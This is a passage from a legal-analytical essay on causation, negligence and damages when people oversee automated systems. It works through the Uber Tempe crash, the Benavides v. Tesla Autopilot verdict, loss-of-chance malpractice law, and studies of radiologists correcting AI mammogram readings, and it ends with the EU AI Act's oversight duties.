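Tempe police calculated that a driver watching the road could have reacted 143 feet before the point of impact and stopped 42.6 feet short of it. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. That likelihood would satisfy a civil court, but a criminal court applying the avoidability approach would need greater certainty.

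When the system first detected Herzberg, the car was coming out of a bend, where drivers do not usually scan the road outside their own lane. The NTSB therefore allowed that an attentive driver might not have seen her until the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. It estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond. Maximum braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight would have stopped the car in time.

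The 1.9-second figure is probably too low. It seems to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds a full stop takes from the time left before impact. But a car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. From 44 mph, at the braking rate the police measured, it needs about 70 feet to stop. An operator could therefore have waited about 2.6 seconds after the bend before braking.

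The police calculation starts later, when the car was 143 feet away, which is about 2.2 seconds at 44 mph. From there it relies on physics and leaves out the possibility that someone watching the road notices a pedestrian late. At 44 mph, a car covers the spare 42.6 feet in two thirds of a second.

Herzberg was certainly visible. She appears on the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found visibility much better than the video suggests. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer in the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. However, that officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, so the test doesn't show how soon someone expecting an empty road would have noticed her.

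Both calculations also fit a driver better than a supervisor. A driver who sees a pedestrian ahead brakes, but an operator first has to judge whether the car will brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An operator who saw Herzberg in good time but gave the system two thirds of a second to respond would have used up the police's entire margin. The choice of lawful alternative matters here too, because an attentive supervisor may react later than an attentive driver.

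Even a late reaction might have saved Herzberg's life. If the 100 feet that the police allowed for stopping was all steady braking, an operator who braked a second later would have hit her at about 20 mph instead of 39. In the English case of *Wilson*, the evidence put a struck pedestrian's risk of death at 7% at 30 mph, and it should be lower at 20. A homicide charge depends on whether attention would have prevented the death, and slowing the car could have done that even without avoiding the collision. The case for causation was therefore probably stronger than the NTSB's "likely" suggests. But neither calculation measures a catch rate, which would require putting trained operators through the same scene, late in a dull shift, and counting how many braked in time.

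### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, according to research the NTSB reviewed. Psychologists call the problem automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to a system that usually works. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. It is less severe in simple tasks and worse when failures are rare, so people tend to watch a more reliable system less closely. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the system in control.

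Whether the difficulty of staying alert affects causation depends on what a court means by "attentive." If the court compares the actual operator with one who is fully alert, the difficulty makes no difference. If it compares them with one who keeps watching the road but loses as much alertness as most people would, the diligent catch rate, D, is lower. The first comparison makes causation easier to prove, but few people can meet that standard for a whole shift.

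The research also gives a company reason to expect lapses and guard against them. Uber instead weakened its safeguards. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events, but it then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor oversight and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

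Some criminal lawyers object to permanent human supervision as a general answer to the dangers of AI. They argue that automation is supposed to relieve people of a task, but a supervisor must stay ready to resume it at any moment. The need to stay ready cancels much of the benefit and demands attention that people cannot sustain. Permanent supervision also fits badly with criminal negligence, which normally depends on whether a person could have foreseen and controlled a danger. An overseer may know only that something could go wrong, which is true of every machine. If that were enough for guilt, almost any malfunction could make the overseer a criminal. France and the United Kingdom have since adopted laws that limit the criminal liability of people in self-driving cars.

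The objection is strongest for an operator whose mind wanders while looking at the road. It is weaker for Vasquez, because the danger was specific and she had been told how to deal with it. Uber's training used motorised dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians crossing in the wrong place, and operators said they met such pedestrians routinely. She could also have put her phone away. The NTSB described her 26.5-second glance as deliberate, though it called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Both can be true, because a bored person is more likely to pick up a phone, but it is still fairer to blame someone for doing that than for failing to stay alert without one.

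### From negligent homicide to endangerment

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The decision to charge only the operator is hard to justify by causation alone, because the evidence that Volvo's emergency braking would have saved Herzberg is about as good as the evidence that an attentive operator would have. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle in 20 ways. The NTSB reports that in 17 of them the car avoided her without any help from a driver, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.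 The real chance of avoiding her was not necessarily 85%, since the 20 variations may not be equally likely and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But in a separate track test with a dummy, the car also either stopped in time or hit the dummy much more slowly.

Fault is harder to establish against Uber. The company had technical reasons for switching off Volvo's automatic braking, and it relied on its operators to brake instead. A prosecutor would have had to prove that this reliance was criminally negligent, and that a particular person or the company was responsible for decisions made by several teams. It was much easier to prove that Vasquez was looking down. This is why critics warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

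Negligent homicide in Arizona requires proof that the accused's negligence caused the death, and the state's criminal code includes the but-for test. Endangerment requires only that the accused recklessly exposed another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. The prosecution does not have to prove that the lapse caused a death, or that anyone died.

An endangerment charge requires proof of recklessness, which is more blameworthy than criminal negligence. A reckless person is aware of a risk and disregards it, whereas a person can be criminally negligent without noticing the risk. An operator who chooses to watch a show while supervising a test car may well be reckless. One who slowly stops noticing the road probably is not, and so might escape an endangerment charge.

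Vasquez's plea left causation undecided. Both sides had other reasons to avoid a trial, so the plea is not evidence that prosecutors would have failed to prove causation. No court had to decide whether to judge Vasquez against an attentive driver or an attentive supervisor.

### Punishing the lapse itself

Under an endangerment offence, a court does not have to choose between the avoidability and risk-increase approaches, because the punishment depends on what the overseer did and not on the harm. Vasquez looked away for 26.5 seconds on the earlier lap, which was worse conduct than looking away for five seconds before the crash, but no one happened to be crossing the road that time.

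An endangerment charge still raises hypothetical questions, because a lapse endangers someone only if attention would have made that person safer. The pharmacist who did not read the order based on swapped blood samples did not add to that patient's danger. A court trying an endangerment charge may therefore need to compare risks much as Roxin does, but a conviction would not attribute the patient's injury to the pharmacist.

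A legislature can remove even that question by banning the conduct. Arizona, for instance, prohibits people from watching broadcast television or other video while driving, whether or not anyone is nearby. Such a rule is easy to apply to someone supervising an automated car, provided the law treats that person as the driver. But it covers harmless lapses as well as dangerous ones, which is a reason to keep the penalties low.

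Luck is harder to eliminate because police and prosecutors seldom learn of a lapse unless someone is hurt. Uber dealt with the 18 operators it caught as an employment matter, while Vasquez was criminally charged after a death. If prosecutors bring endangerment charges only after a death, chance still determines who is punished, even though the offence does not depend on the result. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor whenever an operator looked away for several seconds. Unlike occasional prosecutions, this monitoring treats similar lapses alike.

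A conviction for endangerment also doesn't assign responsibility for the death. This matters most when there is good evidence that the lapse caused the death, as there was in Tempe, where a trial might have established that an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg. It matters much less when a diligent overseer would have caught only 30% of such errors, and punishing the overseer for the lapse rather than the death is then clearly better. Endangerment could also apply to a manager who removes a second operator or sets an impossible pace, provided the manager knew of the danger.

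### A driver and a carmaker in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home from work in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver's constant attention. He was on a call to an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 60 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

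McGee's own responsibility was easy to establish. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) points out that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. He had braked to a stop at that sign dozens of times. Unlike the pharmacist with the old kidney test, he did not need to notice anything subtle, so D was close to one.

Angulo and Benavides's family also sued Tesla, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. They alleged three defects in the car's design: McGee could use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, the car did too little to keep him attentive, and its automatic braking did not respond to a vehicle outside its lane. They also alleged that Tesla had given inadequate warnings. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70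 million for Angulo, and Tesla had to pay only its share of this compensation (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59.0m | $19.5m | $39.5m |
| Dillon Angulo | $70.0m | $23.1m | $46.9m |
| Both | $129.0m | $42.6m | $86.4m |

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

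### Whether better monitoring would have helped

Tesla's car checked a driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. Marquette University Law School explains that the car gave audible warnings and, if the driver ignored them, recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot. The driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee collected 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs believed that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this opinion too speculative, but the judge left the question to the jury.

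Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash. For at least 20 seconds before it, he had his hands on the wheel and was overriding the cruise control with the accelerator. Only four cars at the time monitored drivers with a camera, and only one, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, limited its system to particular roads. Tesla also argues that McGee was reckless, and that measures against complacency would not have stopped him.

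The fact that McGee was holding the wheel is evidence against Tesla as well as for it. He held it while he looked for his phone, so the car was measuring something that did not show whether he was watching the road. The federal road safety regulator later criticised Autopilot for combining weak checks on drivers with permissive conditions of use. Tesla replies that the regulator's investigation came years after McGee's crash and was not about it. Tesla's comparison with other cars is relevant to whether the design was defective, but it does not show whether a better design would have prevented the crash.

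Whether a change to Autopilot would have saved Benavides depends on the change. Another warning would have helped only if McGee had responded to it, and his 23 strikeouts suggest that warnings had little lasting effect on him. Blocking Autopilot for the rest of the drive, or on that road altogether, would not have required his cooperation. But people also drop phones in ordinary cars, and it is uncertain whether he would have bent down if he had known he had to steer. Braking for obstacles outside the lane would not have depended on him either. But Tesla says that no car in 2019 could have avoided a crash at that speed, and that such braking would have caused more false alarms. The improvement most likely to save Benavides was therefore the one Tesla had the weakest duty to provide. Withdrawing the troops posed the same difficulty in the Bemba case.

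Tesla cites a Florida rule that a plaintiff must lose if the probabilities of causation are evenly balanced. The jury evidently thought causation was more likely than not, although the evidence about how McGee would have behaved was much less certain than the evidence about the speed of his car. A criminal court applying the avoidability approach could hardly have convicted anyone at Tesla on such uncertain evidence.

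### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. Insurance Journal quotes her finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page tracking the appeal, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

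Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that the verdict penalises a company for adding one safety feature without adding others, and that manufacturers will respond by leaving such features out. That response is a real risk if juries treat every missing feature as a defect. But a system that takes over part of the driving can make drivers less attentive, as the NTSB's work on complacency suggests, so its manufacturer has more reason to guard against inattention than the maker of an ordinary car.

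Much of the dispute concerns the punitive damages, which depend on how badly a company behaved. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. That does not follow, because a company can behave very badly while contributing less to a crash than the driver did. Tesla's better argument is that Florida sets a high threshold for punitive damages, requiring a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Tesla says that a Florida appeals court found this threshold unmet in 2025, on nearly identical evidence about Autopilot.

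Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict. If it does not, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. Tesla argued in its post-trial motion that the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation, which is about $43 million.

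### What dividing fault leaves open

Tesla and McGee both contributed to the crash, and each could blame the other. By dividing fault, the jury could hold Tesla responsible without excusing McGee. If the jury had had to blame only one of them, it would probably have chosen McGee, who was looking for his phone, and Tesla would have had less reason to improve its driver monitoring.

Tesla's 33% is its share of the fault, not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash. A court divides fault only among people whose conduct it has already found to be a cause, so the jury had to find causation more likely than not before it could assign Tesla any share. Suppose there is only a 33% chance that a pharmacist's lapse caused a $10 million injury. Under the ordinary civil rule, the pharmacist pays nothing, however careless the lapse was. Proportional liability, which scales compensation to the probability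 of causation, would require $3.3 million. A defendant who certainly helped to cause the injury and bears 33% of the fault would owe the same amount, but because of their share of the fault rather than the probability of causation.

Dividing fault therefore does not by itself solve the case of the careless developer and the careless pharmacist, in which the developer omitted a warning that the pharmacist would not have read. Under a strict but-for test, the omission did not cause the harm, so the jury cannot assign the developer a share of the fault unless the court follows Puppe and asks what would have happened if both had been careful.

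There is also no agreed way to calculate the shares. One could measure how much risk each person's care would have removed. In the invented figures for that case, the two failures together raised the chance of a wrong dose from 2% to 100%. If the pharmacist starts reading carefully first, the chance falls by 30 percentage points, and adding the warning then removes another 68. If the developer adds the warning first, the chance doesn't change, and careful reading then removes all 98 points. Averaging the two sequences gives the pharmacist 64 points and the developer 34, or about 65% and 35% of the total. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The result is close to the Miami jury's split only by coincidence. It measures contribution rather than blame, and doesn't account for the developer's greater knowledge or the thousands of other orders that the missing warning affected.

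Dividing the fault can also leave victims without full compensation. Tesla's share covers only a third of the losses in Key Largo, and few private drivers could pay the other $86 million. The punitive damages would more than cover the rest if they are upheld on appeal, although that is not their purpose. Victims would face the same shortfall if a hospital pharmacist were found mostly at fault, unless the hospital or its insurer paid.

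Criminal courts cannot divide responsibility in this way, though they can give a lighter sentence to an overseer whose employer made the lapse likely. Even if a jury in Tempe had thought Uber mostly to blame for Herzberg's death, it would have had to find Vasquez either guilty or not guilty.

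## Radiologists who read scans with AI: missed diagnoses and lost chances

The Key Largo jury could divide the blame because it had first found that both the driver and the carmaker helped cause the crash. Claims over a missed diagnosis often fail before blame can be divided, because the patient was already ill and might have died anyway. Such claims are common in radiology. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties.

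If a radiologist and an AI system both miss a cancer, a court has to ask whether a careful radiologist would have seen it, and then whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient. Judges have argued about the second question for decades.

### All or nothing in England

In 1977 a 13-year-old boy, Stephen Hotson, fell about 12 feet from a tree and broke his hip, according to CaseMine's *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*. The hospital missed the fracture for five days, and he developed a permanent disability. If doctors had found the fracture at once, he would have had a 25% chance of a full recovery. The trial judge awarded him £11,500 for losing that chance (E-lawresources' *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*), but the House of Lords overturned the award in 1987. Whether enough blood vessels had survived to save the joint was already settled when he reached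 the hospital. Because too few had probably survived, he had no chance of recovery in law that the hospital could have caused him to lose.

The House of Lords extended this reasoning in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). Malcolm Gregg showed his doctor a lump under his arm, and the doctor told him it was harmless fatty tissue. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. Statistics from other patients suggested that prompt treatment would have given him a 42% chance of surviving ten years, and that the delay had cut this to 25%. He lost by three votes to two, because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

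Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought this made the doctor's duty "hollow" for any patient whose prospects were already poor. He complained that a patient whose chance of recovery fell from 60% to 40% could win compensation, while one whose chance fell from 40% to nothing could not. Strictly, the first patient should lose as well, because a good chance at the start does not by itself prove that the negligence caused the failure to recover. Of 100 such patients, 60 fail to recover after the negligence, and only 20 of those would have recovered with proper care.

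Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, argued that physical events have definite causes even when nobody can identify them. On his view, a percentage chance reflects only our ignorance of the cause, which the law handles through the burden of proof. He allowed an exception for human choices, under which a claimant can sometimes recover for the lost chance that a third party would have helped, for example by agreeing to a better bargain. But if the outcome depends on what the defendant would have done, the claimant must prove that on the balance of probabilities. A patient who says that an attentive radiologist would have noticed a tumour is making a claim about the defendant, so the exception probably doesn't help the patient.

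### Paying for the chance in Massachusetts

Kimiyoshi Matsuyama complained to his doctor of heartburn and stomach pain from 1995. The doctor knew Matsuyama had a raised risk of stomach cancer, but did not order the tests that would have revealed the cancer until May 1999, and Matsuyama died that October. A jury found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the negligence began. It valued the full damages for his death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, or $328,125, for the lost chance.

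In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court approved this kind of award. The court kept the ordinary standard of proof but changed the definition of the injury. It held that a patient's chance of survival is part of his condition and has value, so a doctor who probably reduced that chance has probably injured him. The court confined the rule to medical malpractice, partly because medicine has reliable survival statistics and partly because doctors undertake to give patients the best chance they can. An English criminal court later rejected a similar argument in *Broughton*.

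The court illustrated its formula with a patient whose chance of survival falls from 45% to 15% because of negligence. The patient's family would receive $600,000 if the negligence had certainly caused the death. Of 100 such patients, 85 die after the negligence, and 30 of those would have lived with proper care (assuming the negligence saves nobody). The probability that the negligence caused any one of these deaths is therefore 30/85, or about 35%.

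| Rule | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 35% is below one half | $0 |
| Massachusetts formula | 45% − 15% = 30% of $600,000 | $180,000 |
| Probability that the negligence caused the death | 30/85 = 35.3% of $600,000 | about $212,000 |
| Full liability for a material increase in risk | 100% of $600,000 | $600,000 |

The Massachusetts formula gives slightly too little when the patient has died. If all 85 families sued, they would receive a total of $15.3 million for negligence that caused 30 deaths worth $18 million. Subtracting one chance from the other makes sense for someone like Gregg, who was still alive when he lost his case and might still have survived. Once a patient has died, the court knows that he was not one of the 15 survivors. Rhee, in *Loss of Chance, Probabilistic Cause, and Damage Calculations* (2013), argues that the *Matsuyama* formula is mistaken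 and that courts in Indiana, Ohio and several other states have made the same error.

### The objection to proportional awards

Baroness Hale agreed with Lord Hoffmann in *Gregg*, mainly because she could not see how the two rules could coexist. The doctor would face "heads you lose everything, tails I win something", because a claimant with a strong case would demand full compensation and one with a weak case would ask for a share.

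An invented example supports her. Suppose negligent doctors miss 200 cancers, and all 200 patients die. With proper care, 100 of them would each have had a 60% chance of survival and the other 100 a 40% chance, so the negligence caused about 100 deaths. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the first 100 families receive full compensation and the others nothing. The doctors pay the right total, but some of the money goes to the wrong families. If each family in the second group also receives 40% of a full award, the doctors pay the equivalent of 140 full awards.

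Massachusetts has this problem. According to *Loss of Chance*, the state's model jury instructions, jurors consider the lost chance only if they have decided that the negligence did not cause the death, so patients with strong cases can still receive full damages.

One reply is to award proportional damages in every case. The first group would then receive 60% each and the second 40%, and the doctors would pay for exactly 100 deaths. Hale saw this option but disliked it, because people who now win in full would lose part of their compensation, and expert evidence would become more complicated even in simple cases. Those are real drawbacks, but the claimants who would lose money are now paid in full despite a substantial chance that the defendant did them no harm. Proportional damages in every case would therefore be fairer than the rule Massachusetts adopted, though they would require a much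 larger change in the law than either court was willing to make.

### How mock jurors treat a disagreement with AI

Bernstein and colleagues tested how people judge a radiologist who used AI, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI, and in the others the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

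| What jurors heard about the brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | half |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its error rate | one third |
| AI found the bleed | nearly three quarters |

The radiologist missed the same bleed each time, so the differences came from what jurors heard about the software. Some of this makes sense, because ignoring an alert can be a worse lapse than missing a bleed unaided. The alert shows that the bleed was detectable, at least by a machine, and gives the radiologist a reason to look again. But jurors gave a single verdict on liability, so the results do not show whether the alert changed their view of the radiologist's care or of what more care would have achieved. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and, once they learn that it makes mistakes,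 become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it.

Of the error rates, the false omission rate most clearly helped the radiologist. It is the share of scans cleared by the AI that contain a bleed. This figure can easily mislead, because if 2% of scans contain a bleed, a useless program that cleared every scan would have a false omission rate of only 2%. A low rate may make it reasonable to rely on the AI, but it does not show that this particular bleed was hard to see. To judge that, jurors would need to know how often radiologists find the bleeds that the AI misses.

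In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same team then varied how the radiologist used the AI. The 282 participants considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When he had read the scan once, with the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When he had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. Participants were judging whether he had met his duty of care, and reading the scan twice is some evidence that he had. It is also some evidence about causation, since a bleed that someone misses twice may be hard to see. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the bleed too.

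Doctors share some of the public's attitudes. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge an imaginary doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose harmed a patient. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. German physicians, whose views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, gave an average of 6.07 to a doctor who chose a non-standard dose on the AI's advice and 5.31 to one who did so against its advice. Americans also rated the doctor who followed the AI higher, by 5.16 to 4.74, while German lay people made no clear distinction. The researchers told everyone that the treatment had caused the harm, so these ratings concern only whether the doctor was careless.

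### Does the AI's own miss excuse the reader?

A radiologist could argue that if software built to find cancer missed a tumour, a careful person would probably have missed it too. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, a South Korean study, can help test that argument. It compared AI with radiologists' original readings of mammograms from women who had already had breast cancer and later developed it in the other breast.

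| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it | Share radiologists found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the cancer | 205 | 66 | 76% |
| AI missed the cancer | 38 | 145 | 21% |

The argument has some force, because radiologists found 54% of all 454 cancers but only 21% of those the AI missed. Suppose a radiologist signs a report without looking at the scan, so that the attributable fraction equals D. If D is the radiologists' detection rate, a civil court that knew only the overall rate would find for the patient, while one that also knew the AI had missed the cancer would find for the radiologist.

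But 21% is far from zero, and it is an average for ordinary readings, so an especially careful reader might do better. Many of the women also had an ultrasound scan at about the same time, which may have changed how closely radiologists studied the mammogram.

AI and people also tend to miss different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers had caught, but not both. Those the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. When the tumour is large, an AI miss is therefore weaker evidence that a careful radiologist would have missed it too, because software seldom overlooks large tumours for the same reasons as a tired radiologist. The best evidence is the scan itself. A court could ask several radiologists to read it among other scans, without telling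 them which patient had sued, much as the hospital did with the pharmacist's colleagues.

This defence also doesn't excuse the radiologist from looking. The AI's failure to find a cancer can lower the estimate of D, but if part of the radiologist's job is to catch what the AI misses, that part matters only when the AI has missed a cancer.

### How often radiologists correct the AI

Wrong advice can make radiologists much less accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers,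 and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

A newer experiment found that training gave much more protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) asked 20 trainee radiologists to choose the next step for imaginary patients. When the AI's estimate of the cancer risk was wrong, early-stage trainees chose correctly 45.3% of the time, down from 77.3%. Advanced trainees only fell from 90.7% to 89.3%. However, the trainees worked from written descriptions, so they did not have to spot anything on a scan, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. The trainees were more like a pharmacist who has both kidney tests side by side than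 one who must think to open the record.

In the experiment closest to an overseer's work, from Strasbourg, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check first readings of mammograms from 220 women (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*). The first reader was sometimes AI and sometimes another radiologist. Overall, the second readers corrected 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%) and 193 of 394 false alarms (49%). They corrected the AI better than they corrected colleagues, mainly because they rejected more of its false alarms. They also made more corrections when they knew who or what had done the first reading.

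The rates varied with the type of error. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. A single catch rate for all AI errors would hide that difference, as it did with glaring and subtle dosing errors.

Checking also did harm, because the second readers wrongly dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found. If they had approved every first reading without looking, 52 cancers would have been missed. With checking, 32 of those were still missed, and the 13 wrong dismissals brought the total to 45. This does not weaken the claim of a patient whose cancer the AI missed, but checking reduced total misses by much less than 38%.

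### What screening programmes add

Large studies of AI in breast screening have had more favourable results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) followed 463,094 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, without recalling more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the randomised MASAI trial also found that AI increased cancer detection and reduced radiologists' workload.

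Radiologists using AI may detect more cancers because it draws their attention to ones they would otherwise have missed, so a higher detection rate does not measure how often they caught the AI's mistakes. In MASAI, the software sent scans with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist instead of two. That saves a great deal of work, but if the AI underestimates the risk, there is no second radiologist to notice the error.

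These results also do not show how workload affects the catch rate, because the experiments by Dratsch, by Dusunceli Atman and by Sossavi did not vary the number of scans their readers had to read. To estimate what a careful radiologist would have caught at the end of a busy shift, a court would have to extrapolate from people working under easier conditions.

Experience affects how many cancers radiologists find even before the AI makes a mistake. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, reports that consultants found 68.5% of cancers without AI and 70.5% with it, while junior residents found 56.9% and 61.6%. A court must therefore decide whether to compare a junior radiologist with a careful junior or a careful consultant.

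### Choosing figures for D and L

These studies offer several possible values of D for a radiologist who is supposed to correct an AI system.

| Study | What it measured | Possible D |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Cancers missed by AI that radiologists found separately | 21% |
| Sossavi and colleagues | Missed cancers that a second reader corrected | 38% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings by very experienced readers after wrong advice | 45.5% |
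| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct decisions by advanced trainees after wrong advice | 89.3% |

The Strasbourg figure is the best match for a missed tumour because it comes from readers who looked at real scans and had to find something another reader had missed, but it combines mistakes by AI with mistakes by people. The trainees' figure is the worst match, though it could be useful if the radiologist had seen the tumour and wrongly accepted the AI's assessment that it was harmless.

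L is harder to estimate for a radiologist who looks at the scan but trusts the AI too much, because researchers don't recruit people to neglect scans. A court might use the 45.5% from Dratsch's experienced readers as L instead of D, and take the 82.3% they achieved with correct advice as D. The attributable fraction would then be 0.368/0.545, or about 68%, enough for a civil claim. But the 82.3% overstates how well those readers would have done alone, because the correct advice helped them. Using the 45.5% as L also treats ordinary automation bias as a lapse, although the readers were presumably trying to do their job.

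Experimental conditions probably raise both D and L. In the Strasbourg study, 85 of the 220 women had cancer, so the radiologists had good reason to search hard. The AI missed roughly one cancer in six. In ordinary screening, where about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a radiologist would see about one cancer missed by the AI for every 1,000 women. People watch less carefully for something so rare, so D is likely to be lower in practice. L is likely to be lower too, because even the least attentive participant in an experiment usually looks at each scan.

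The two errors do not necessarily cancel out. If an experiment gives a D of 0.5 and an L of 0.2, the attributable fraction is 37.5%. If the real figures are 0.3 and zero, the true fraction is 30%, and if they are 0.45 and zero, it is 45%.

A patient must also show that finding the cancer would have helped. Suppose a radiologist approves the AI's result without looking, and the missed cancer reduces the patient's chance of survival from 45% to 15%. If D is 38%, careful reading would have raised that chance by 0.38 × 30, or 11.4 percentage points. Applying the Massachusetts formula to both uncertainties would give the family $68,400 out of $600,000. The award would be $37,800 if D were 21% and about $160,000 if D were 89%.

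Neither *Gregg* nor *Matsuyama* required this extra step, because a referral or a proper test would have revealed the cancer. Under Lord Hoffmann's rule about a defendant's own conduct, an English court would probably stop at the first stage. With a D of 38%, careful reading would probably not have found the tumour, so the family would receive nothing. A Massachusetts court might do the same, because the patient must still prove that the negligence probably reduced the chance of survival. But the family could reply that a careful reading was itself a chance of survival, which the radiologist took away by not looking.

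## European Union law: the duty to oversee AI and the withdrawn presumption of causation

A patient who blames a radiologist for missing a cancer has to prove what a careful reading would have shown, and loses if the evidence is too weak. The European Union considered moving part of that burden to the companies and institutions that develop and use AI. Its 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A proposed companion law on liability would have let courts presume that a breach of such a duty had caused the system's error, but the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, withdrew the proposal in 2025.

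### What providers and deployers have to do

High-risk systems include AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as education, asylum and criminal justice. The Act divides responsibility for overseeing them between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In the drug-order example, the software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and a pharmacist who works for the hospital is neither.

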